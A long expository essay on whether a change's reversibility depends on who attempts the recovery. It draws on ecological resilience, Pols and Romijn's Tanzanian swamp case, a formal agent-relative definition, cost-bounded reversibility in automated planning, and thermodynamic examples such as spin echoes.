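# Whether recoverability depends on who is doing the recovering

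## What recovery means and why it matters who attempts it

A change is reversible if someone or something can restore what changed to its earlier condition within stated limits of cost, time and accuracy. Suppose a man deletes family photographs from his computer's hard disk and empties the recycle bin. He can't recover them, but a technician with recovery software often can, because deleting a file from a hard disk usually removes only the record of where the file is, and the contents remain until the computer overwrites them. If the man keeps using the computer for a few months, new files will probably overwrite the photographs, and then the technician won't be able to recover them either.

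We could say that the deletion was irreversible for the owner but, for a time, reversible for the technician. We could also say that it was simply reversible until the data was overwritten, and that the owner happened to lack the software. The two descriptions agree on every physical detail, but they differ on whether reversibility is a feature of the change itself or a relation between the change and the party that would have to undo it. That party, here called the recovering agent, can be a person, a group, an institution or a machine.

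Who attempts the recovery matters a good deal for a polluted lake, a collapsed fishery or a captured government, though hardly at all for photographs. This is because people write rules about irreversible harm, and somebody has to apply them. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) quote a maxim of the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III against disturbing an ecosystem so that "we cannot, if we later wish, put it back as it was". Anyone applying the maxim has to decide who "we" refers to.

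### Disturbance, return and repair

A disturbance is an event or pressure that moves a system away from its usual condition, such as a fire, a drought, some years of heavy fishing or a steady inflow of sewage. Judging whether the system has recovered requires a reference state, the earlier or acceptable condition against which recovery is measured. This state can be hard to choose. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, retells the history of a small crater lake in Italy. For centuries the lake stayed poor in nutrients and life while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC, Roman builders laid the Via Cassia, which subtly altered the flow of water, and the lake turned quite suddenly towards eutrophication, an overload of nutrients that feeds algae. Someone restoring the lake today could aim for its condition before the road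 or its condition a century ago, and by the more recent standard the Roman change would not count as damage.

Recoverability is a looser standard than reversibility. A system is recoverable if it can regain acceptable functioning, even if it doesn't return exactly to its earlier state. Compensation, such as a payment to the man with the empty disk, makes up for a loss with a different good and restores nothing.

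Some systems recover without help once the disturbance stops. Holling (1973) acknowledges that certain badly disturbed systems have recovered fully, and that most of them were open systems, which plants and animals could reinvade from outside. Other systems stay as the disturbance left them. On many arid cattle lands of the western United States, shrubs and small trees such as mesquite and cholla have displaced the grass. Holling cites a seventeen-year experiment that varied the intensity of grazing. Once the trees were large and dense enough to take most of the soil's moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back, and someone had to remove the trees and shrubs.

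"It will not come back" can therefore mean that the system will not return by itself, or that it will not return whatever anyone does. Only the first is true of the shrub-covered range. Environmental writers often don't say which they mean.

### Holling's two kinds of resilience

C. S. Holling, an ecologist then at the University of British Columbia, wrote the 1973 paper because he thought his field paid too much attention to equilibrium. He separated two properties that ecologists had been treating as one. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and persist with the same internal relationships.

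Holling's best example of the difference is the spruce budworm, a forest insect in eastern Canada. It is usually very rare, but it has broken out six times since the early 1700s, each time killing much of the mature balsam fir. This system is unstable, but the outbreaks make room for spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise crowd out, and young fir grows to feed a later generation of budworm. Holling concluded that the forest persists because of these fluctuations.

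Holling returned to this contrast two decades later and renamed the two ideas in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience, the older and more traditional idea, is resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and speed of return to it. Ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different way of working. A manager can increase one while reducing the other. For example, wild herds on the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa used to graze in intense bursts, which preserved a mixture of deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses and more productive ones that needed more water. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The productive grasses took over and yields rose for a while, but the land lost its protection against drought. Woody shrubs could then take over after the kind of dry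 spell the grassland had previously survived.

The word's meaning has changed a great deal since. Thorén (2021), in *Resilience*, calls the concept "famously messy" and thinks it has become messier with time, but Holling's two senses are enough for the question of recovery.

### The ball and the basin

Ecologists usually explain all this with a ball on a hilly surface. *Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner et al., 2003) gives a careful version. Each point on the surface is a possible state of the system, such as a particular combination of population sizes for all its species, and the ball marks the current state. Left alone, the ball rolls downhill and settles at the bottom of a valley, or basin. A disturbance pushes it up the side. Engineering resilience is how quickly the ball rolls back, which depends on how steep the side is. Ecological resilience is how hard a push it takes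 to send the ball over the rim, which depends on how wide the basin is.

A surface with two basins represents a system with alternative stable states, meaning it can persist in either of two states under the same outside conditions. A regime shift is a large, lasting change from one self-maintaining state to another. A violent event can cause one by pushing the ball over the rim. Outside conditions can also cause one by slowly reshaping the surface, making the basin under the ball shallower and narrower until a small shock is enough. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001) that slow reshaping gives little warning, because the state of the system barely changes while its basin shrinks.

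If conditions worsen until the ball's basin vanishes, the ball rolls into the neighbouring one. Restoring the conditions that held just before the collapse brings back the first basin, but the ball stays in the second, behind a ridge. It rolls back only when conditions improve well past that point and the second basin vanishes too. In this behaviour, called hysteresis, the system returns by a different path from the one it left by, so undoing the cause by the same amount does not undo the effect. Scheffer and colleagues capture it in one short equation that applies to both lakes and spreading deserts. Hysteresis is common where there are alternative stable states, though Beisner and coauthors argue that it is not strictly necessary, because an equilibrium may in some cases return along the same path it left by.

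Someone attempting a recovery can either reshape the surface by changing outside conditions or push the ball directly by changing the system's state. A control variable is anything an agent can change to move the system, and different agents have access to different control variables. On the shrub-covered range, the number of cattle is an outside condition, while the shrubs are part of the state. Clearing the shrubs therefore pushes the ball, but selling the herd leaves it where it is. A rancher who owns the cattle but cannot pay for clearing can reduce the herd, but that no longer helps.

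In this picture, resilience can also be unwelcome. A shrubland or an algae-filled lake can sit in a wide, steep basin of its own, and the recovering agent has to move the system out of it.

Something similar happens in human affairs. Holling noted in 1996 that economists had found more than one stable outcome in the competition between technologies, where increasing returns favour whichever gets ahead. Lock-in occurs when a society's institutions or values persist for a very long time because they are hard to change. Habit, cost or sunk investment may make them so, and so may people who want them to last.

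### Two answers

None of Holling's definitions includes an agent. In 1973 he wrote that resilience is "the property of the system", which was the right choice for his purposes, since he wanted to know whether forests and fish stocks persist. Somebody with a ruined lake wants to know whether they can get it back. They can use the size of the basin of attraction to work out how much disturbance would dislodge the lake from its present state, but not whether they have the money, machinery or legal authority to cause that disturbance.

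Holling's 1996 essay briefly mentions someone who does the recovering. He describes "irreversible or slowly reversible states" as ones from which only explicit management intervention can bring back the earlier self-sustaining state, with no assurance of success. On this usage, a state can be irreversible even though a manager might reverse it. Holling does not describe the manager, but a well-funded agency and a village council would presumably not do equally well.

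On the system view, reversibility is a property of the system, because its basins and thresholds don't depend on whether anyone has the means to act on them. Scheffer and colleagues explain that when loggers fell a cloud forest, they remove the canopy on which cloud moisture condenses, and the site can become too dry for the forest to regrow. That mechanism is the same no matter who tries to restore the forest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, follows the system view in the glossary of its latest full assessment, which Buhr and colleagues reproduce. The glossary defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale, which the reader chooses, if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than that.

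The system view has advantages. Two research groups can reach the same verdict without knowing anyone's budget, and the verdict does not change because a ministry loses its funding. The view also gives some protection against convenient optimism. Buhr and colleagues warn that people can strategically use claims about whether damaged ecosystems can be repaired to justify action or inaction. In the case of the photographs, a defender of the system view would separate what the recovery requires from who has it, which the relational description treats as one fact. The defender would then say that the missing software is a fact about the owner, not the disk.

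It is hard to decide which interventions count. If none count, as in the climate panel's definition, the shrub-covered range is irreversible even though a crew with machinery could clear it. If every conceivable intervention counts, very little is irreversible. Published definitions fall at various points between these extremes. Under one by the climate scientist Tim Lenton, which Buhr and colleagues include in their collection, a change is irreversible if the system fails to return once the cause drops back below the tipping point, so that recovery takes a larger reduction. This pattern is called hysteresis. A typology by Gordon and colleagues puts hysteresis in a separate, milder category and reserves "irreversible" for cases in which no shift back is possible. The same change in a lake could therefore be irreversible under Lenton's definition but not under Gordon's, even if both agreed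 on how the lake behaves. Common usage doesn't settle the question either, because 74.7% of the 91 articles in the review that made substantive use of the terms did not define them.

On the relational view, calling a change reversible is incomplete without saying for whom. Pols and Romijn, in *Irreversible Social Change*, hold that a change can only be irreversible for a certain party. (Pols is also an author of the 2025 review.) Like "affordable", "reversible" then depends on the agent and its means, so a full statement has to specify these as well as the reference state and the deadline. Field scientists sometimes treat reversibility this way without saying so. Scheffer and colleagues judge that the loss of woodland to people and elephants in parts of Botswana and Tanzania is probably irreversible unless the number of plant-eating animals falls again, which they think unlikely because the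 national parks want to attract tourists. That obstacle is a policy, so a park service with other priorities would have a better chance of restoring the same woodland.

Not every use of "relative" in the literature supports the relational view. Buhr and colleagues distinguish relative irreversibility from a categorical or terminal kind, such as extinction, but by "relative" they mean relative to the scales of time and space that concern people. If a glacier needs a thousand years to regrow, that is true for rich and poor people alike. The relational view can also account for terminal irreversibility, as the case where no agent, however capable, can bring about recovery.

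A more worrying objection is that the relational view makes excuses too easy. A polluter could call any damage reversible by pointing to some body rich enough to repair it, and an idle agency could call damage irreversible by claiming that it lacks the means to repair it. Both claims can at least be checked, because the relational view treats reversibility as means-relative. It depends on the agent's physical and informational means, not on the agent's opinions. The owner of the disk cannot recover his photographs by believing that he can, and an auditor can find out whether an agency has dredgers.

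One might try to reconcile the two views by drawing the system's boundary more widely, but the system view would then lose most of its content. Beisner and coauthors show how easily the boundary can be moved. In one of their fishery models, humans are outside the system, and fishing directly changes the number of fish. In another, fishing responds quickly to the state of the stock, and the fishers are part of the system as predators. One could likewise treat a lake and its water authority as a single system and call reversibility a property of the pair. This keeps the wording of the system view, but replacing the water authority now produces a different system with a different answer about reversibility.

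The remaining dispute is whether one can state the requirements of a recovery without mentioning who attempts it. Recovering the photographs takes the software, an hour or two, and a disk that nobody has used since the loss, whoever attempts it. If lakes, fisheries and institutions are similar, the system view needs only an added list of who has the required resources. That list will not be enough if the requirements themselves change with the agent, for instance because the damage has weakened the agent or because a rival is working against it. One can test this by holding the system, the reference state and the deadline fixed and changing only the recovering agent.

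## Defining reversibility relative to an agent

Reversibility is hard to define because every change is irreversible in the sense that nobody can bring back an earlier moment, yet with enough time, energy and resources someone could in principle undo the effects of any change. Neither sense helps in deciding what to protect, since neither distinguishes one change from another. Pols and Romijn (2017) begin their analysis in *Evaluating irreversible social harms* with this puzzle, citing Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001). The legal scholar Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, also grants that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows.

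The claim that everything is irreversible depends on counting the date as part of what has to be restored. People who want a lake returned to its 1950 condition don't need the year to be 1950 again, so leaving the date out of the reference state is enough to answer the claim. The claim that nothing is irreversible depends on allowing unlimited effort, so any limit would answer it. That limit could be the same for everybody. For example, a change could count as irreversible if undoing it would take more than a century or a billion euros, much as the climate panel's definition sets a time scale. The puzzle therefore shows that the word "irreversible" needs a limit, but not that the limit has to come from an agent.

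Pols and Romijn base the limit on the people whom the change affects, for a practical reason. If a community's fertile soil is washing away, its well-being depends on whether its members can reverse the erosion on a human time scale, not on whether the erosion is physically reversible or brief on a geological one. With a limit of a billion euros, the erosion might count as reversible, but the farmers would be no better off.

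Pols and Romijn stated the idea most exactly in their 2013 conference paper, where they define a change as irreversible for a party X if and only if it meets three conditions. First, its effects will probably last at least X's lifetime. Second, X does not have, and cannot acquire, the capacities and resources to undo them. Third, the effects include either destroying something that X has reason to consider irreplaceable or creating something that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

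The agent can be anything from one person to the whole of humanity. A new law may be irreversible for a citizen but not for the government, and a 99-year land lease may be reversible for a country but not for a farmer who will die before it ends. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if all of humanity together could not meaningfully reverse it, and give the death of a language's last speaker as an example. A change is locally irreversible if only some part of humanity cannot reverse it. By 2017 they had replaced this yes-or-no definition with a scale that has jumps. One jump comes when individuals can no longer cope and their community has to help, and a larger one comes when the community can't cope either and depends on a government or an international organisation.

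### The swamp at Kisarawe

Both papers apply the idea to biofuel plantations in Tanzania. The British company Sun Biofuels took a 99-year lease on land in Kisarawe District to grow nearly 2,000 hectares of jatropha, an oilseed shrub. The company destroyed a swamp that local people relied on for water in the dry months. Fetching water had taken a 15 to 30 minute walk, but now it could take a walk of up to 10 kilometres. Plantation wages were too low to buy the food people had previously grown or gathered. The company went bankrupt after five years, but the swamp did not come back, and another foreign investor took over the land for a livestock ranch.

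Pols and Romijn grade each harm from 1 to 3 on its duration, its revoking costs (what it would take to undo the change) and how hard the loss is to replace. The swamp gets a 3 on all three. For revoking costs, a 1 means the community can manage without help, and a 3 means repair is practically unaffordable and would need extensive outside help that is available only in theory. The villagers could not pay for the heavy earth-moving machinery and operators needed to dig the soil back up.

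Sun belonged to a large multinational that, according to Pols and Romijn, could absorb the project's losses rather easily. This parent company could presumably have hired an excavator. If it were the recovering agent, and the swamp, the reference state and the deadline stayed the same, the revoking costs would drop to a 1 or a 2.

The relational view predicts this, but the system view can accommodate it. Anyone digging out the swamp would need machines, operators and permission to work on the leased land, and the villagers happen to have none of these. An assessor who stopped after listing the requirements could have truthfully written "reversible with earth-moving equipment" and misled everyone who needed the water.

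Pols and Romijn concede that their grades are partly subjective. They also report no attempt to restore the swamp, so it is an assumption that digging would have brought the water back.

Their other examples show that an agent's means can be of quite different kinds. The lease also transferred the land from village to state ownership, and Tanzania has no legal procedure for giving it back. A land-rights organisation with volunteer lawyers spent several years in the High Court in Dar es Salaam trying to solve this problem, without success. The villagers lack a legal power, which machinery cannot provide but a legislature could presumably create. Sun had also enclosed an ancestral graveyard and barred the public from it. Some access returned a few years later, after local organisations and journalists had pressed hard for it, so the effective means there was publicity.

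### Three variables and three senses

Pols and Romijn grade a harm under three headings that come from the economist Verbruggen. His *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013) defines reversibility as the ability to keep a system performing its function and to restore that performance if it is lost. He treats it as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end, and he uses duration, revoking costs and substitutability to place a change on that scale. The definition doesn't specify who has this ability, although an ability has to belong to someone.

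All three variables depend on the agent or the victim. Physical facts determine how many years an effect lasts, but whether that is a long time depends on who is waiting. Hiring an excavator may cost everyone in the district the same amount, but that amount may be trivial for a multinational and unaffordable for a village. Substitutability depends on how much people value a thing's function and how much they value that particular thing. Pols and Romijn use the example of a pair of escargot tongs, which a new pair replaces perfectly well. Many people would not consider a rebuilt Eiffel Tower a full replacement for the original.

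They object that definitions based only on how a system functions, like Verbruggen's, leave out things that people value for their own sake, such as graves and sacred groves. This objection is fair to his definition but less fair to his variable, because he makes substitutability depend on the weights given to "strict identity" or to functional performance. They also borrow Humphrey's example of a loaf of bread, which may compensate someone for a lost glass of water but is no substitute for it. The better-equipped maternity clinic that Sun promised but never delivered would have been compensation of this kind.

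Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes three senses of the word (thermodynamic, medical and economic), whereas Verbruggen has three measures of one concept. For each sense, Manson identifies what sort of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. On an everyday reading of these labels, a single event can be irreversible in one sense and not in another. If a barn burns down and the insurer pays for a new one, nobody can restore the burnt timber, but the farmer's business is back where it was. Two people who argue about whether the loss was irreversible may only be using the word differently. Sunstein's two readings differ in a similar way. One concerns option value, and so what it would cost to keep or regain a choice. The other concerns the uniqueness of what has been lost, which is closer to Verbruggen's substitutability.

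Natural scientists rarely say which sense they mean. Buhr and colleagues selected their 91 articles from 14,705 database records on human-caused environmental change, after assessing the full text of 996 papers. Most of the 91 left the term undefined, yet 54.9% used it as a key criterion or category of the research. Most (87.9%) stated or implied a spatial scale, but 18.7% gave no time scale or an unclear one.

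None of the definitions that Buhr and colleagues reproduce in their review names a recovering agent, though one, for changes in subsurface structure, requires that the change resist remediation as well as natural processes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they deliberately excluded research on social-ecological systems and work focused on human well-being or resource management, where one would expect definitions to mention an agent. They do cite the rangeland researchers Miller and Bestelmeyer, who hold that reversibility often depends on costs and public support.

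The review's distinction between relative and categorical irreversibility is also less firm than it appears, because what is technically possible depends on the techniques someone has at a given time. The review calls a change categorically irreversible when no reversal is technically or ontologically possible, and its examples include heavy water pollution as well as extinction. But whether anyone can clean heavily polluted water depends a good deal on what treatment they have. Buhr and colleagues observe that even extinction might one day depend on human motivation and technology, if attempts to recreate lost species succeed.

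### An exact definition

Verbruggen's variables provide most of a definition. Duration becomes a deadline, revoking costs become a budget, and substitutability becomes a decision about which end states to accept. The definition also needs an agent and a chance of success. A change is recoverable for an agent if some policy open to that agent has at least a stated probability of bringing the system to an acceptable state within a stated budget and deadline. A policy here is a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise, so it can include second attempts and changes of plan.

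In symbols, let s be the damaged state, G the set of acceptable states, k the budget, T the deadline and p the required probability. Let Π(A) be the set of policies open to agent A. The agent's best chance of recovery is

R(A) is the maximum, over all policies π in Π(A), of the probability that the system reaches G by time T at a total cost of at most k, given that it starts in s and A follows π.

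The change is recoverable for A if R(A) ≥ p. Reversibility is the stricter case in which G contains only the reference state, to within a stated accuracy. If a brief return isn't good enough, one can define G to include how long the return must last, for instance by counting a lake as recovered only once it has stayed clear for five summers.

A bicycle lock with three number dials has 1,000 combinations. If each try takes ten seconds, an owner who has forgotten the number can test 60 combinations in ten minutes, which gives a 6% chance of opening the lock. In three hours, the owner is certain to open it. A friend who remembers the number needs ten seconds. A neighbour with bolt cutters is nearly as fast, but that counts only if a ruined lock is acceptable.

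The example also shows why information must count among the agent's means. The owner is physically able to dial the three digits that open the lock. If the existence of a successful sequence of movements were enough, the lock would not be an obstacle to anyone. A policy can therefore use only what the agent knows or can find out. The friend can follow the policy "dial the number you remember", but the owner cannot because the owner does not remember the number.

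The definition also deals with a difficulty in the 2013 version, which depends on whether X is "unable to acquire" the necessary resources. The villagers of Kisarawe could have petitioned a ministry, sued the company or looked for a donor. These are policies too, and each had some chance of getting them an excavator before the next dry season. When Pols and Romijn describe help as obtainable only in theory, they in effect put that chance close to zero.

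Nobody can calculate R for the swamp, and measurement can't settle the choice of k, T and p. To some extent the formula only moves the vagueness into its parameters, but this is useful because it lets two assessors who disagree find out whether they disagree about the price of an excavator, the generosity of donors or how long a village can be expected to wait.

### What it costs to undo an order

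*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines reversibility for automated planning, a field of AI research in which a program searches for actions that lead to a goal. In its models, every action has a fixed cost and may have more than one outcome. An action is k-bounded reversible if the program can return to the state it was in before the action at a cost of no more than k. Weak k-bounded reversibility requires that, whatever the action's outcome, at least one path back costs k or less, though the program may need luck to follow it. The strong form requires a policy that returns the program to its earlier state at a cost of k or less whatever happens.

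Their example is a program that shops online for a customer. It can search for items, add an item to the cart, remove it, order it, cancel the order before it ships, and return the item afterwards. Returning an item costs 10 units, and every other action costs 1. Adding an item sometimes fails because the product has become unavailable, which leaves the program with nothing selected.

Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible with k = 1. If the item is in the cart, the program removes it for 1 unit, and if the item has become unavailable, the program searches again for 1 unit. Suppose instead that the program has placed an order and has to get back to having the item in the cart. If the order has not shipped, the program cancels, searches and adds, which takes 3 units. If the order has shipped, it returns the item, searches and adds, which takes 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 units. Weak reversibility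 has to cover both outcomes, so its budget is 12 even when every step goes well.

No finite budget covers the worst case, because the final step, adding the item, can fail, and the program then has to search and add again for another 2 units. The cost after shipping may be 12, 14, 16 or any higher even number. Canonaco and colleagues assume that if the program repeats an action forever, every possible outcome keeps occurring, so it is bound to recover eventually.

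They do not assign probabilities to outcomes, but doing so shows why the definition includes p. Suppose adding an item fails one time in ten. Then a budget of 12 is enough to undo a shipped order with 90% probability, 14 with 99% and 16 with 99.9%. A customer who insisted on certainty would have to call the order irreversible whatever the budget, which seems the wrong description of a purchase that one can nearly always undo with a budget of 14.

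This model represents the agent through the list of actions and their costs. For a customer who lives above the shop and can return things for 1 unit, the weak budget for undoing an order falls from 12 to 3. The model also resolves half of Humphrey's puzzle. Its states record the stage of the purchase but not the date, so getting the item back into the cart returns the system to the same state.

Canonaco and colleagues also ran their method on 1,871 actions from a standard set of planning problems. They certified 900 as weakly reversible. Of those, 383 had a finite worst-case budget, while 506 had a guaranteed recovery but no upper limit on the budget. Nearly all of the 506 came from one of the twenty problem domains, so the proportion is weak evidence about actions in general. They certified another 158 as irreversible from every state in which the action is possible, and left 813 unclassified.

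### By whom, for whom, judged by whom and as of when

The statement that the loss of the swamp was irreversible leaves out four things, and writers on the subject often conflate some of them. Pols and Romijn make reversibility depend on the capacities, values and resources "of those affected", which conflates who would do the recovering with who has suffered the loss. In Kisarawe that did little harm, because nobody else seemed likely to act. As a general definition, it assumes that the victims would do the repairs, and it leaves the company out of the assessment just when a court might want to know what the company could have repaired. Pols and Romijn themselves distinguish the two parties when they remark that a government may be able to reverse what a community cannot.

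In the definition above, the policies are those available to the recovering agent, but the people who bear the loss should have a say in the deadline and in what counts as acceptable. For the swamp, a sensible deadline is the villagers' next dry season, even if the company does the digging. The people who bear the loss cannot always be the ones who repair it. Spiekermann's *Irreversible Loss* (2022) lists duties to future generations as a possible reason to avoid some irreversible losses, and people who do not exist yet cannot repair anything today.

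Someone also has to judge whether the result is good enough. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that even where something can be done about a loss, it may not be enough, or outsiders may never know whether it is. Suppose Sun had drilled a borehole beside the village. An engineer measuring litres per day might have recorded a full recovery, while a herder who used to water cattle at the swamp might have disagreed. Pols and Romijn (2013) seek a middle position by basing their definition on what X "has reason to consider" irreplaceable, which gives the herder's view some authority but lets others ask for the reasons behind it.

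This makes recoverability relative in a second way, distinct from the first. An auditor can check whether an agency has excavators, but deciding whether a borehole is an acceptable replacement for a swamp takes a value judgement that no audit can settle. Once someone with the standing to make that judgement has done so, and has fixed the deadline and the budget, the remaining question is whether the agency has the means, which is a factual matter.

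The answer also depends on the date of the assessment. An assessor who visited Kisarawe soon after Sun closed the graveyard would have found no access to it, but some years later would have found partial access. Laws are a harder case, since almost any law might be repealed one day. Pols and Romijn nonetheless advise policy-makers to treat a law with no expiry date as permanent when they evaluate it. That is prudent for someone deciding whether to pass the law, but it doesn't follow that the law's opponents should regard it as irreversible.

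A judgment of reversibility needs two dates, the one on which the assessor counts the agent's means and the one by which recovery has to happen. Buhr and colleagues report that researchers may call a change reversible with centuries in mind, while managers think in years or decades. A scientist and a park manager could therefore agree on every fact about a meadow and still give opposite answers about whether a change to it is reversible. Two influential studies of climate tipping points in their review distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

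### Adding powers

Under this definition, a more powerful agent is at least as good at recovery as a less powerful one, provided that it can do everything the less powerful one can. Suppose that a second agent, A′, has every policy in Π(A) and some others, and that everything else is fixed, including the damaged system, the acceptable states, the prices, the budget and the deadline. Then R(A′) ≥ R(A), because A′ can follow whichever policy gives A its best chance, with the same chance of success. For the same reason, more information, a larger budget, a later deadline or a broader set of acceptable states cannot make recovery less likely.

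Canonaco and colleagues rely on a result of this kind. To save computation, their method looks only for ways back that use a limited set of actions. Any budget it finds is an upper bound on the true one, since allowing more actions can reveal a way back that needs a smaller budget and cannot increase the budget needed for the known way. They also show that if a program may follow any instruction from two combined sets of recovery instructions, the best-case budget does not rise. However, the program may lose its guarantee of getting back, because an added instruction can lead it off the path. The result about R(A′) concerns the best that an agent could do, so an agent that tries out every power it has may still do worse than one with fewer.

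Many agents cannot be ranked in this way. A company has excavators, and the villagers may know where the water used to collect, so neither can do everything the other can. An agent with the means of both could do at least as much as either. Pooling the means of all humanity gives Pols and Romijn's universal irreversibility, because if everyone together cannot reverse a change, no smaller group can.

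Arguing in the other direction is riskier, because a change can be reversible for humanity as a whole but irreversible for every agent that actually exists. Pols and Romijn say that a coordinated international effort could address some large losses that local people cannot, such as deforestation or the drying up of large water resources. But humanity acting together could carry out policies that no existing government or organisation can. Someone might assemble the necessary coalition, but doing so is itself a policy, with its own cost and chance of failing.

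As long as everything else stays fixed, the system view and the relational view describe the same facts in different ways. The system, the acceptable states and the limits determine which policies would work, and the agent determines only which of those policies are available. Someone who holds the system view can list the policies that work and then look for an agent who can carry one out.

The condition can fail in two ways. First, the agent's powers may depend on the thing that has been damaged. A port with a big fleet and healthy tax revenues has more means than a small inland town before the fish disappear, but perhaps fewer afterwards, so ranking them by their earlier powers would be misleading. Second, other people may react to the agent. If the villagers got an excavator and the leaseholder responded by putting guards around the plantation, a plan to use the excavator that would have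 worked on unguarded land would fail. In both cases, we can't list the requirements first and then look for a suitable agent.

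## Whether any change is irreversible for every agent

Some losses seem final whoever tries to undo them. The usual examples are deaths, extinctions and burnt manuscripts. Naming a recovering agent would add nothing in these cases, and a defender of the system view could say that only these changes are truly irreversible and all others are merely hard to undo. The second law of thermodynamics appears to provide a more general example. In its original form, it states that heat cannot pass from a colder body to a warmer one unless something else also changes. A cup of tea cools to room temperature, and the room never heats it up again.

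### Energy we cannot direct

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought that the second law of thermodynamics depended partly on what we are able to do. In 1878 he described dissipated energy as energy "we cannot lay hold of and direct at pleasure." An engineer can use the motion of a piston because its molecules move together, but nobody can gather up the motion of the molecules in a hot brake disc, which move in every direction. Maxwell compared this to a neatly written notebook, which does not look confused to its owner or to someone who cannot read, but may look hopelessly confused to any other reader. Similarly, a being that could follow and catch every molecule would have no notion of dissipated energy, and neither would a being that could not use energy at all. Energy seems to become unavailable only to beings in between, such as us, who can use some forms of it but not others.

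In *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics*, the philosopher of physics Myrvold (2011) coined the term "means-relative" for the view that heat, work and entropy (a quantity that rises as energy becomes less available for work) depend on an agent's means of gathering information about a system and manipulating it. Myrvold thinks calling them subjective would be misleading, because the limits on those means are physical.

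He develops one of Maxwell's arguments using two characters, Alice and Bob. A partition divides a container into two compartments, each full of gas at the same temperature and pressure. Bob thinks both contain the same gas. Alice knows the gases differ, and she has two membranes, each of which lets one gas through and blocks the other. If Bob removes the partition, the gases mix, and as far as he can tell nothing has happened. Alice instead replaces the partition with her membranes and lets each gas push against the membrane that blocks it. Both gases expand to fill the container, lifting a weight and drawing heat from the surroundings.

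With equal compartments, one mole of each gas and a temperature of 300 kelvin (about 27°C), Alice can get at most 2RT ln 2 of work, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. That is about 3,460 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres. Bob sees that a weight has been lifted, some heat has been lost and the gas seems to be in the same state as before. To him, Alice has turned heat entirely into work, which the second law rules out. Alice sees no violation, because she used up a resource, the separation of the two gases.

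She can also undo the mixing by pushing the membranes back, which takes at least another 3,460 joules. Bob can't undo it, but he doesn't think he has lost anything either. This complicates the relational view, since an agent's means can affect which states it can tell apart, as well as which it can reach. A clear case of a change that one party can reverse and another cannot requires a third person, such as a hospital technician who can identify the two gases and knows that the pure gas she needs is gone, but has no membranes to recover it.

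Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, argue that entropy can be objective even if it differs between Alice and Bob. They compare it to the time between two events in special relativity, which depends on the observer's frame of reference. Once someone names the frame, all observers agree on the time. Similarly, Alice and Bob can agree on how much work a person with membranes can extract and how much a person without them can. Robertson and Prunkl grant that such quantities are less fundamental than absolute ones, but deny that this makes them less objective. The same reasoning applies to the swamp at Kisarawe. The company's engineers can check and accept that the change is irreversible for the village, even though the company could reverse it.

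Wallace (2014), in *Thermodynamics as control theory*, treats thermodynamics as a theory of which changes of state an agent can bring about using operations from a fixed list. The list has the same role as the set of available policies in the definition of recoverability.

### A decay that one pulse undoes

A change can look irreversible to someone who lacks the operation that would reverse it. Hahn (1950), in *Spin Echoes*, describes an experiment that shows this, using liquids such as glycerine, whose hydrogen nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, the direction of each nucleus circles around the field, like the axis of a leaning spinning top, and circles faster where the field is stronger.

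Hahn placed a sample inside a coil in a strong magnet and tipped the nuclei sideways with a short radio pulse. At first the nuclei circled together, and their combined magnetism produced a signal in the coil. But the magnet's field was slightly uneven, so some nuclei circled faster than others. Soon they pointed in all directions, their magnetism cancelled out and the signal vanished. Hahn then applied a second pulse, and after a wait as long as the gap between the pulses, the signal came back by itself. In one set of recordings the pulses were 0.0005 seconds apart, so this echo arrived about 0.001 seconds after the first pulse.

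Hahn used two identical quarter-turn pulses, but the arithmetic is easier if the second pulse is a half-turn, as in Balian's *Information in statistical physics*. Suppose a nucleus circles faster than average and gains an angle d every second. After t seconds it is ahead by dt. The half-turn flips the whole arrangement over, so the nucleus is now behind by dt. It is still in the same part of the field, so it still gains d every second. After another t seconds, its position relative to the average is −dt + dt = 0. This holds for any d, so all the nuclei line up again at time 2t.

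Just before the second pulse, someone who measures only the total magnetism can't distinguish the sample from one that has settled into equilibrium. Balian compares this observer to the audience at a conjuring show, who can't see that the shuffling has kept some order in the pack. The experimenter knows from the sample's history that the direction of each nucleus still matches the strength of the field around it. The experimenter doesn't need to measure or steer individual nuclei, because one pulse applied to the whole sample is enough. Balian takes the experiment to show that "irreversibility itself is relative".

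The echo need not break the second law. According to *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010), the usual definitions of entropy, applied to the spins alone, give a value that falls after the second pulse. But the directions of the nuclei become correlated with their positions during the experiment, and an entropy that accounts for both never falls. A defender of the system view can therefore say, correctly, that the order was in the sample all along, but a laboratory that did not know about the second pulse could not have used it.

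The nuclei also disturb one another, and Hahn's pulse did not reverse those interactions, so the echo grew weaker as the wait grew longer. In the early 1970s Won-Kyu Rhim, Alex Pines and John Waugh reversed this second kind of decay as well, though Balian remarks that it would be natural to think it irreversible, like the effect of collisions in a gas. In a version that Balian describes, a strong radio field is applied between two quarter-turn pulses. During that time the interactions in effect run backwards at half speed, so undoing the decay takes at least twice as long as the decay did.

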